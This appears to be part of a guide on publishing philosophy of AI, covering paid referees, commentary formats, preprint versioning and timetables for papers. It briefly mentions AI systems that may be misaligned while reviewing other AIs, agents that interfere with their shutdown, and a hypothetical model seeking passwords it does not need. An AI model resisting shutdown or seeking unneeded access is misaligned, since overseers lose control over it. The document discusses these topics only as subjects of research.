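Very speculative philosophy probably remains outside the scope of these venues, because an idea that is unclear to its author is rarely precise enough to be wrong. This could exclude work that later proves important. But referees can do little with such an idea except ask what it means, and forum readers can ask that sooner. The objection about counting goals is a definite claim, so Riedel's worry applies to it much less.

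When submissions opened, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review, three of which present mathematical results. One of these works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if each reviewer may be misaligned. The fourth paper surveys the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. It already had more referees than any of the others, which suggests that a paper without new theorems can attract interest.

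### Paying referees

The April plan gives a formula as one possible starting point. Let *n* be the number of pages without appendices, and *w* the number of weeks by which the referee beats a four-week deadline. Let *q* be 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and let *s* be 1 if the referee also writes the summary and 0 otherwise. The payment in dollars is:

*q* × (100 + 20*n*) + 100*w* + 300*s*

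An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished within three weeks, earns $500 plus a $100 speed bonus, or $600 in total. An excellent review of the same paper, finished within two weeks, earns $1,000 plus a $200 speed bonus, and the referee gets another $300 for writing the summary, for a total of $1,500. For a paper of this length, an excellent rating adds $500 and each week saved adds $100, so referees gain little by rushing if they lose the higher rating as a result.

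For short papers, most of the payment would reward speed. An ordinary review of the philosopher's four-page objection would earn $180 if it arrived on time and $480 if it arrived three weeks early. The editors expect the work of reviewing to grow roughly in proportion to length. That may be true of proofs and experiments, but a referee can spend a day deciding whether a four-page philosophical argument begs the question. The editors could solve this by setting a higher minimum payment for short conceptual papers. They already say that payment could depend on difficulty as well as length.

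They think an average of about $3,000 per paper is a reasonable amount to spend on referees. ODYSSEY had budgeted about $850, for two and a half reviews at $300 each and a summary at $100. They compare the $3,000 with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce, and with the $1,000 to $5,000 that many journals charge authors for open access. The comparison with open-access fees makes the plan look a little cheaper than it is, because the journal also has to pay for reviews of papers it rejects. If it accepted one in four of the papers it reviewed, it would spend nearly $12,000 on referees for each paper it published.

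Payment could also weaken the motives that make people referee for free. The editors mention the well-known case of Israeli day-care centres, where more parents arrived late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Referees might similarly start asking whether $600 is enough for their time, rather than reviewing out of duty to the field. This worry is weaker where that sense of duty is already failing, and philosophers already decline most invitations to referee.

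An editor judging the reviews could also be generous to friends, and a referee paid the lower rate may suspect it was for reaching an unwelcome verdict. Government researchers and foreign students often cannot accept payment. The editors will let them direct the money to a charity but admit that this is a much weaker incentive. They also accept that outsiders may see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

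They generally answer that they will treat payment as an experiment and change or abandon it if it goes badly. This is sensible, but they will need a comparison. If the first reviews are quick and thorough, the cause could be the money, the novelty of the journal or the enthusiasm of its first volunteers. They could learn more by randomly varying the speed bonus between papers and publishing the results.

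### Whether the journal is fast

Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, half the time TMLR was designed to take for a decision alone. The new journal's home page gave no turnaround figure on 22 October, and any figure would have meant little because the editors had begun inviting papers only about seven weeks earlier. They have promised to publish aggregated data on the review process.

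On the day of the public launch, the four listed papers needed nine referees in total and had three. Two papers had none. It was too early to tell whether recruitment is slow, but finding referees could take up much of the month. If it takes 18 days, as the BJPS's figures suggest, and paid referees report within three weeks, the author could wait 39 days for the reports, with discussion, revision and the summary still to come.

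The Alignment Journal's editors hope to save time with AI. Language models would suggest referees to the editor, who could easily ignore bad suggestions. The editors are also building a system to find checkable mistakes before a paper goes to referees. They may later use it to return flawed papers to authors automatically, but only if tests show that it is accurate. Referees would also see an AI report, costing about $30, after writing their own.

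The best evidence the editors cite comes from AAAI, a large AI conference that gave each of 22,977 papers one extra review by AI. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and took less than a day. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, especially finding technical errors. However, the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said they had changed their evaluation of a paper. Newer models may do better, but even with an AI report that is good at finding errors, the referees would still have to decide whether the objection about counting goals matters.

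Until the journal adopts formal governance rules, its eight senior editors are to make acceptance decisions by consensus, which could take up some of the time that AI saves. This process is manageable with four papers but would be difficult with four hundred.

In 2025 Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel considered letting authors update published papers almost instantly, while keeping the reviewed version available and clearly marked. This would have made speed less important. They also considered having papers reviewed again if somebody later found a problem. The rules of September 2026 instead describe the published article as definitive and unchanging. This is familiar from ordinary philosophy journals, but an author who learns about a relevant new model a week after publication has to put the correction somewhere else.

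### Critics and replies in Philosophy of AI

The journal *Philosophy of AI* uses a more traditional form of review, though its way of publishing disagreement is less common. Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller founded it because no existing journal dealt only with the philosophy of AI. In *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, Löhr (2025) explains that review is double-anonymous and that neither authors nor readers pay. The journal covers topics from ethics and political philosophy to metaphysics and the philosophy of language, including much that the Alignment Journal currently declines.

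The first volume opens with a target article, an article that the journal publishes with responses from critics. In it, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne divide the argument that AI will destroy humanity into two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that they will destroy us if they do. Cappelen and his co-authors call each way a premise could be false a "survival story", and each story has its own evidence and policy implications. For example, the reasons to think AI will stop improving are quite different from the reasons to think it will become powerful but harmless.

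The target article appeared in June 2025, and four commentaries, including Vredenburgh's, followed in December. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) answered each of them in *AI Survival Stories* on 25 December. In a second exchange in the same volume, the first response came sooner. Steffen Koch argued in June that language models can refer to things in the world, Mitchell Green published a response in August, and Koch replied in December.

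Six months is slow compared with the LessWrong discussion of the timing problem, which started about four weeks after that article went online. But critics in *Philosophy of AI* get a citable publication, while the people who found problems with the timing argument got only karma. The format therefore rewards critics without paying them. Readers can also see how the authors defend their paper, which a referee's few-paragraph summary can hardly convey.

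The two formats help at different stages. Referees at the Alignment Journal can get an argument changed before publication, and their summary is available to the first readers. Commentaries come after the target article is final, so anyone who read it between June and December read it without them. But the delay lets critics use evidence newer than the article, and six months is long enough for that to be useful in assessing a premise such as the claim that AI will become extremely powerful.

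Löhr does not report how long the journal takes to review a paper, so the wait before June can't be worked out from the dates of these exchanges. The format also depends on finding people willing to write responses. The first volume had four articles that were not replies, and two of them received a published response. The philosopher with the objection about counting goals could submit it there without revealing a name to the referees, but could not be sure that anyone would answer it in print.

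## Keeping an argument current during slow review

Philosophers have little control over how long referees take, but they can decide which of their claims depend on current AI systems and when to recheck them. Most of this work is best done before submission, because journals allow fewer changes as a paper gets closer to print.

### Before submission

The philosopher should list every premise that a new model could make false. For each one, the list should give the date of the last check, the systems the premise covers and the finding that would overturn it. For the paper on counting goals, the list might look like this, with a premise that needs no checking included for contrast:

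| Premise | Last checked | Systems | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most goals" means nothing until someone says how to count goals | No date needed | None | An argument that every reasonable way of counting gives the same answer |
| Training does not pick goals by any such count | 11 January 2027 | All models trained by present methods | Evidence that trained models' goals vary as much as a random draw |
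| Current chatbots show little sign of seeking power | 11 January 2027 | Public models, by name and version number | Repeated tests in which one of them seeks money or access that its task does not require |

The premise about training could fail if companies changed their methods, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't about any particular model. The philosopher should also fill in the last column before any awkward result appears, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss the result as irrelevant.

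Dating a claim keeps it true but may not keep the argument current. "In tests published by January 2027, chatbots showed little sign of seeking power" will still be true in 2030, but it won't be enough to support the conclusion that chatbots are safe, because readers will want to know about the chatbots they are using then. The philosopher can find out how much of the argument depends on a dated premise by deleting it and seeing what still follows. The objection to counting goals still holds without the remark about chatbots, so the remark can go in a single dated paragraph that is easy to replace.

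### During review

Springer Nature, which publishes *Philosophical Studies*, lets authors post preprints at any time during review. In its *Preprint Sharing* policy, the publisher asks them to tell the journal about the preprint and later link it to the published article. The policy defines a preprint as a version from before formal peer review, so it is unclear whether authors may post a text they have rewritten to satisfy referees. Correcting a claim about a new model is probably safe, since the correction does not come from the referees.

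Every change to a public arXiv paper creates a new version, and the old ones stay online permanently, according to *Submission Version Availability*. In *To replace an article*, arXiv asks authors to upload a replacement at most once a week and to give a reason, because otherwise readers "will generally assume the worst". arXiv leaves replacements out of its daily emails after the fifth version, so an author who uses five versions to fix typos will find it harder to tell readers about an important correction.

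PhilArchive normally lists every version of a paper uploaded since the archive launched in October 2017, but authors can hide older versions. For example, it lists downloadable versions of a paper by Ludwig, El-Hani and colleagues (2023) from 23 and 24 September 2023 and 10 April 2024. Critics who quote an early version should keep a copy in case the author hides it.

Checking the list every three months and after each major release is probably enough. The philosopher needs to upload a new version only if something in the last column has happened.

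Some journals restrict what authors can post, and lists of their policies may be wrong. In a comment on Daily Nous' *PhilArchive*, Nicole Wyatt wrote that PhilPapers listed the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* as allowing authors to archive their papers, but her acceptance email from the journal had forbidden posting on PhilPapers at all. PhilPapers then updated its list, but authors should still go by the agreement they sign.

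### At revision and at proof

A revise and resubmit is usually the last chance to change a journal article freely. The philosopher should check the whole list of claims then, even if the referees asked about only one premise. The philosopher should also tell the editor which claims have changed because of new evidence. If all the changes are in one dated paragraph, the referees will not have to assess the rest of the argument again.

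Springer's *Checking the article* tells authors to expect page proofs about two weeks after they complete the publishing forms. They can correct typesetting errors in the proofs, but they need the responsible editor's approval to add new results or change the title. If a new model has falsified a premise since acceptance, the philosopher should write to the editor immediately and suggest a replacement sentence. An editor will probably accept an added date, such as "in January 2027", more readily than a new paragraph that no referee has read.

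An author cannot use the gap between the online date and the issue date to update an argument. *Economics & Philosophy*, a Cambridge University Press journal, allows no revisions once an article is online, even though the editor assigns it to an issue later. The final check therefore has to come before the online date.

### After publication

Publishers have procedures for correcting mistakes in published articles, but a premise that became false after publication wasn't a mistake. Springer's *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising* provides for corrections when an error affects an article's accuracy but doesn't substantially invalidate its conclusion. Springer Nature's *Post-publication journal corrections* says that the publisher usually issues corrections only for errors that fundamentally affect the content or the publication record. Neither rule seems to cover a claim that a later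 model has made out of date.

Springer Nature's journals may also publish comments, called Matters Arising, on an article and invite its authors to reply. These comments should reflect only what people knew when the authors wrote the article. This is fair to the authors, who could not have tested a model that did not yet exist, but it excludes comments on later developments, which would be the most useful kind to somebody reading an old paper on AI.

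Cambridge University Press publishes addenda when an article needs important extra information. An addendum must not contradict the article or fix an error. In principle, the philosopher could use one to report that a new model behaved as the paper predicted, but not that a new model's behavior refuted the paper.

F1000's *Article versioning* describes how authors can publish new versions of an article, marking any changes to the abstract. A philosopher whose article is in an ordinary philosophy journal has to publish the update elsewhere. A short note on the preprint's page or on LessWrong is enough if the outdated claim was only an illustration. If the claim supported the conclusion, the philosopher should write a new article that says the claim is outdated.

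Copyright can limit what authors do with the accepted text. For subscription articles in Springer's journals, *Self-archiving, manuscript deposition, and digital preservation* lets authors put the accepted manuscript on their own website immediately and in an institutional repository after twelve months, but they may not "enhance" it. This seems to forbid adding an update to the manuscript, so a separate note is safer. If the article is open access, authors can deposit the final PDF in any suitable repository on publication.

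arXiv accepts errata and expanded versions, but files them under the paper's original number, which contains the year and month of the first version. An update written in 2028 would still have a number from January 2027. The philosopher should therefore put the new date in the comments field, where readers can see it before opening the file.

### The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free online reference work begun in 1995, already combines peer review with regular updates. Experts write its entries and keep them current. Members of its editorial board referee all substantial changes, using software that can show the old and new texts side by side.

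The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content* asks authors to update their entries, typically every four or five years. They must also respond to criticism that the editor considers valid by a negotiated deadline. If they miss it, the editors may move the entry to the archives until it is revised. Authors should cut discussions that are no longer central so that the entry does not grow with each revision.

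The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy archives a fixed edition on the 21st of March, June, September and December. *How to Cite the SEP* recommends citing one of these editions, since a quoted passage may disappear from the current text. The encyclopedia's public log of changes, *What's New* (2026), lists 17 new entries and 78 revised ones between 17 August and 18 November 2026. All but seven of the revisions changed the main text. The encyclopedia had nearly 1,800 entries in 2023. At this pace, revising all of them once would take about six years, somewhat longer than the editors intend.

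Vincent Müller has revised his encyclopedia entry on the ethics of AI while keeping its original structure largely intact. The entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), was published about seven months after a draft numbered 0.96 (Müller 2019), which is still on PhilArchive. The current version describes AI as it stood in early 2026, and gives that date when it discusses where progress might lead. Müller thinks more has probably been written on the subject since the first version than in all the time before it, but he found that his original ordering of the problems had held up reasonably well.

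A philosopher can copy the fixed editions, the log of changes and the rule against growing longer, but the interval of four or five years is too long for claims about current models. At its present rate, the task length METR measures would double more than 13 times in four years. Entry writers also may not raise objections missing from the published literature, so they can cover a new problem only after somebody else has published on it.

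The encyclopedia's refereeing is harder to copy. Its readers know that an expert has approved the current wording, but when an author updates a preprint after a journal has accepted the paper, no referee has checked the new part.

### A timetable for a theorem about shutdown

Suppose the philosopher also has a theorem, in the style of Thornley's, showing that agents with certain preferences will interfere with their shutdown button, and finishes the draft in the second week of January 2027. The proof will not go out of date, so the philosopher can choose a venue more for its prestige and known decision date than for its speed. ICML suits the paper well because the deadline is only days away.

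| Date | Step | Options it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2027 | Send ICML the abstract | None |
| 22 January | Send ICML the full paper | Journals and other conferences, until ICML decides |
| 25 January | Post a named preprint on arXiv and a summary on LessWrong | Reliable anonymity at a later journal |
| 3 May | ICML decides | If it accepts, journal publication of the same paper |
| 17 May | After a rejection, submit to *Philosophical Studies* | Other journals, and probably NeurIPS |
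| 20 August | First verdict, asking for revisions | None |
| 19 October | Return the revised paper | None |
| 22 January 2028 | Acceptance | Free changes to the text |
| 22 April 2028 | Online date | All changes except formal corrections |

The dates after 17 May use the average delays given earlier and assume that *Philosophical Studies* accepts the paper after one revision. The journal says in its *Aims and scope* that it welcomes papers that apply formal techniques to philosophical problems. If ICML accepts the theorem, the philosopher can present it in Rio de Janeiro in the first week of August 2027, more than eight months before the journal would put it online.

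Administrative steps could disrupt the plan, so a philosopher without an institutional email address should create an OpenReview profile in December, and a first-time arXiv author should arrange an endorsement by then.

If ICML rejects the paper in May, NeurIPS may be the better choice. If NeurIPS keeps its 2026 dates, its deadline will come three days after ICML's decision. A second conference makes sense if the reviewers found a gap in the proof that the philosopher can fix in those three days. If they accepted the proof but didn't think it would interest machine learning researchers, a journal would be more promising.

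An author who cares more about anonymity should try the journal first. A paper sent to the BJPS on 11 January would probably have a verdict by April, in time to submit to NeurIPS in May. The author would miss ICML and would have to keep the draft private until the verdict. The BJPS considers only one paper per author at a time, so any other paper would have to go elsewhere.

The Philosophical Review's *Submission Guidelines* are stricter, because they exclude work already published even in part. If ICML published the theorem, the journal would not consider it. The journal also limits authors to one submission a year, so a philosopher who submitted there first, in January, could not send it anything else until January 2028.

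Whichever route the philosopher takes, only the paper's introduction is likely to need updating. The philosopher can check its model-dependent premises before each submission and before the final version.

### A timetable for an argument about current models

Suppose the philosopher turns the remark about chatbots into a separate paper. It argues that current models rarely seek power, so the number of possible goals that favour power is a poor guide to what training produces. People need to read this paper while its evidence is current, so the philosopher posts it on the forum first.

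| Date | Step | Options it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Post a short version on LessWrong and submit it to the Alignment Forum | Reliable anonymity at any later venue |
| 1 February | Upload the full paper to PhilArchive | None |
| 15 February | Submit to TMLR | Conferences and other journals, until TMLR decides |
| Mid-April | TMLR decides, if it keeps to two months | If it accepts, publication of the same paper elsewhere |
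| Early May | After a rejection, submit to the NeurIPS position paper track and an ICML workshop | The NeurIPS main track and all journals |
| 5 or 6 August | Discuss the paper at the workshop | None |
| Late September | NeurIPS decides | If it accepts, journal publication of the same paper |
| 4 October | After a rejection, send the lasting part to a philosophy journal | Other journals |

The timetable leaves out ICML's 22 January deadline because eleven days is too short to get useful criticism on LessWrong and rewrite the paper. ICLR's deadline for its 2027 conference passed in September 2026. PhilArchive is a better host than arXiv until TMLR accepts the paper, because arXiv might class it as a position paper.

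TMLR judges papers mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, so the philosopher would have to report the tests carefully and keep the conclusion modest. If TMLR has neither decided nor sent any reviews by the end of April, it makes sense to withdraw the paper and send it to NeurIPS. If favourable reviews have arrived, the philosopher should wait, because the NeurIPS position paper track has been much more selective than the main track.

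NeurIPS doesn't let authors change the text between May and late September, and it allows only small changes to the title and abstract after that, so neither should depend on a claim that a summer release could overturn. "Counting goals is a poor guide to training" would be a safer title than "Chatbots do not seek power". The philosopher can still update the PhilArchive version and ask specialists at the August workshop about newer evidence.

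By October, the evidence from January will be nine months old. The philosopher should then send a journal only the conditional argument that, if trained models rarely seek power, we can learn little about the effects of training from the number of goals that favour power. *Philosophy* would be a reasonable choice. According to its Cambridge University Press guidelines, the journal discourages needless technicality, promises triple-anonymous review and aims to decide within two months. The philosopher's public posts since January would make the anonymity less reliable.

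Even if *Philosophy* took only two months for each of two rounds, with 60 days for revision and 91 for production, the article would appear online around July 2028. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept growing at METR's rate, it would by then be about 30 times what it was when the philosopher finished the draft. The article would therefore have to present any claims about the models of January 2027 as history.

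### Signs that updating has failed

A referee may ask for tests of newer models at every round. By the earlier estimate, revision and re-review take about five months, so another model will probably have been released before each new round begins. The philosopher could ask the editor to agree to a cut-off date for models, such as the day of the first submission, and discuss later models in one dated paragraph. If the argument does not depend on the tests, the philosopher should consider removing them. If a referee objects, the argument may depend on the tests in a way the philosopher missed.

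A thesis that keeps changing to fit the latest release is more worrying. Suppose version 1 says that chatbots do not seek power. A new model then tries to obtain passwords it does not need, and version 2 says that chatbots rarely succeed in gaining power. After one succeeds, version 3 says that they do not want power for its own sake. Each claim might be defensible, but the philosopher made each revision to avoid the latest counterexample.

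The list made before submission helps detect this. If something in the last column has happened and the paper still reaches the same conclusion, the philosopher should explain why to readers. Sometimes there is a good explanation, such as other support for the conclusion. If there isn't, the philosopher should publicly give up the claim. Withdrawing a paper on arXiv adds a version that states the reason, and the earlier versions remain available.

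Readers may also still cite an old version. arXiv shows the newest version by default, but if a citation has no version number, readers can't tell which text its author read. Others may cite the journal article because it is the official version, and never see the updated preprint. If new papers keep criticising a sentence the philosopher has already corrected, the correction is probably too hard to find. A dated list of changes on the first page of the preprint would help, and so would a link to it from the philosopher's website.

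### Whether critics still have a stable text

Someone might object that constant updating leaves critics with no stable text. A critic could spend three months answering a paper and then learn that the author has changed the argument. Authors could also use updates to avoid admitting that a critic was right.

Numbered versions solve part of the problem, because a critic can cite a specific version and readers can check it. This works well on arXiv, which keeps every version, but less well on PhilArchive, where authors can hide old ones. It works worst on a forum if an author edits a post without saying so.

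However, a permanent copy does not make it worthwhile to criticise a text that its author has abandoned. For criticism to stay relevant, the main argument has to stay the same while the evidence changes. The philosopher should update only the dated premises and publish a new thesis as a new paper. Sharing an arXiv number does not guarantee that two versions make the same argument, since arXiv lets an author file several attempts at a famous proof as versions of one paper, even if the content changes completely.

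The fixed text of a journal article lets readers judge whether the argument was good when the author made it, which is a different question from whether its conclusion is true now. An author can help readers with both questions by leaving the article unchanged and keeping a short, dated update beside it.

Critics may also need to update what they write. arXiv gives a comment on a paper and the author's reply separate numbers, and asks both sides to continue the discussion by replacing those two texts. If a criticism leads the philosopher to change the argument, the note on the new version should name the critic. Otherwise later readers of the criticism won't find the mistake it describes, and may think the critic misread the paper.
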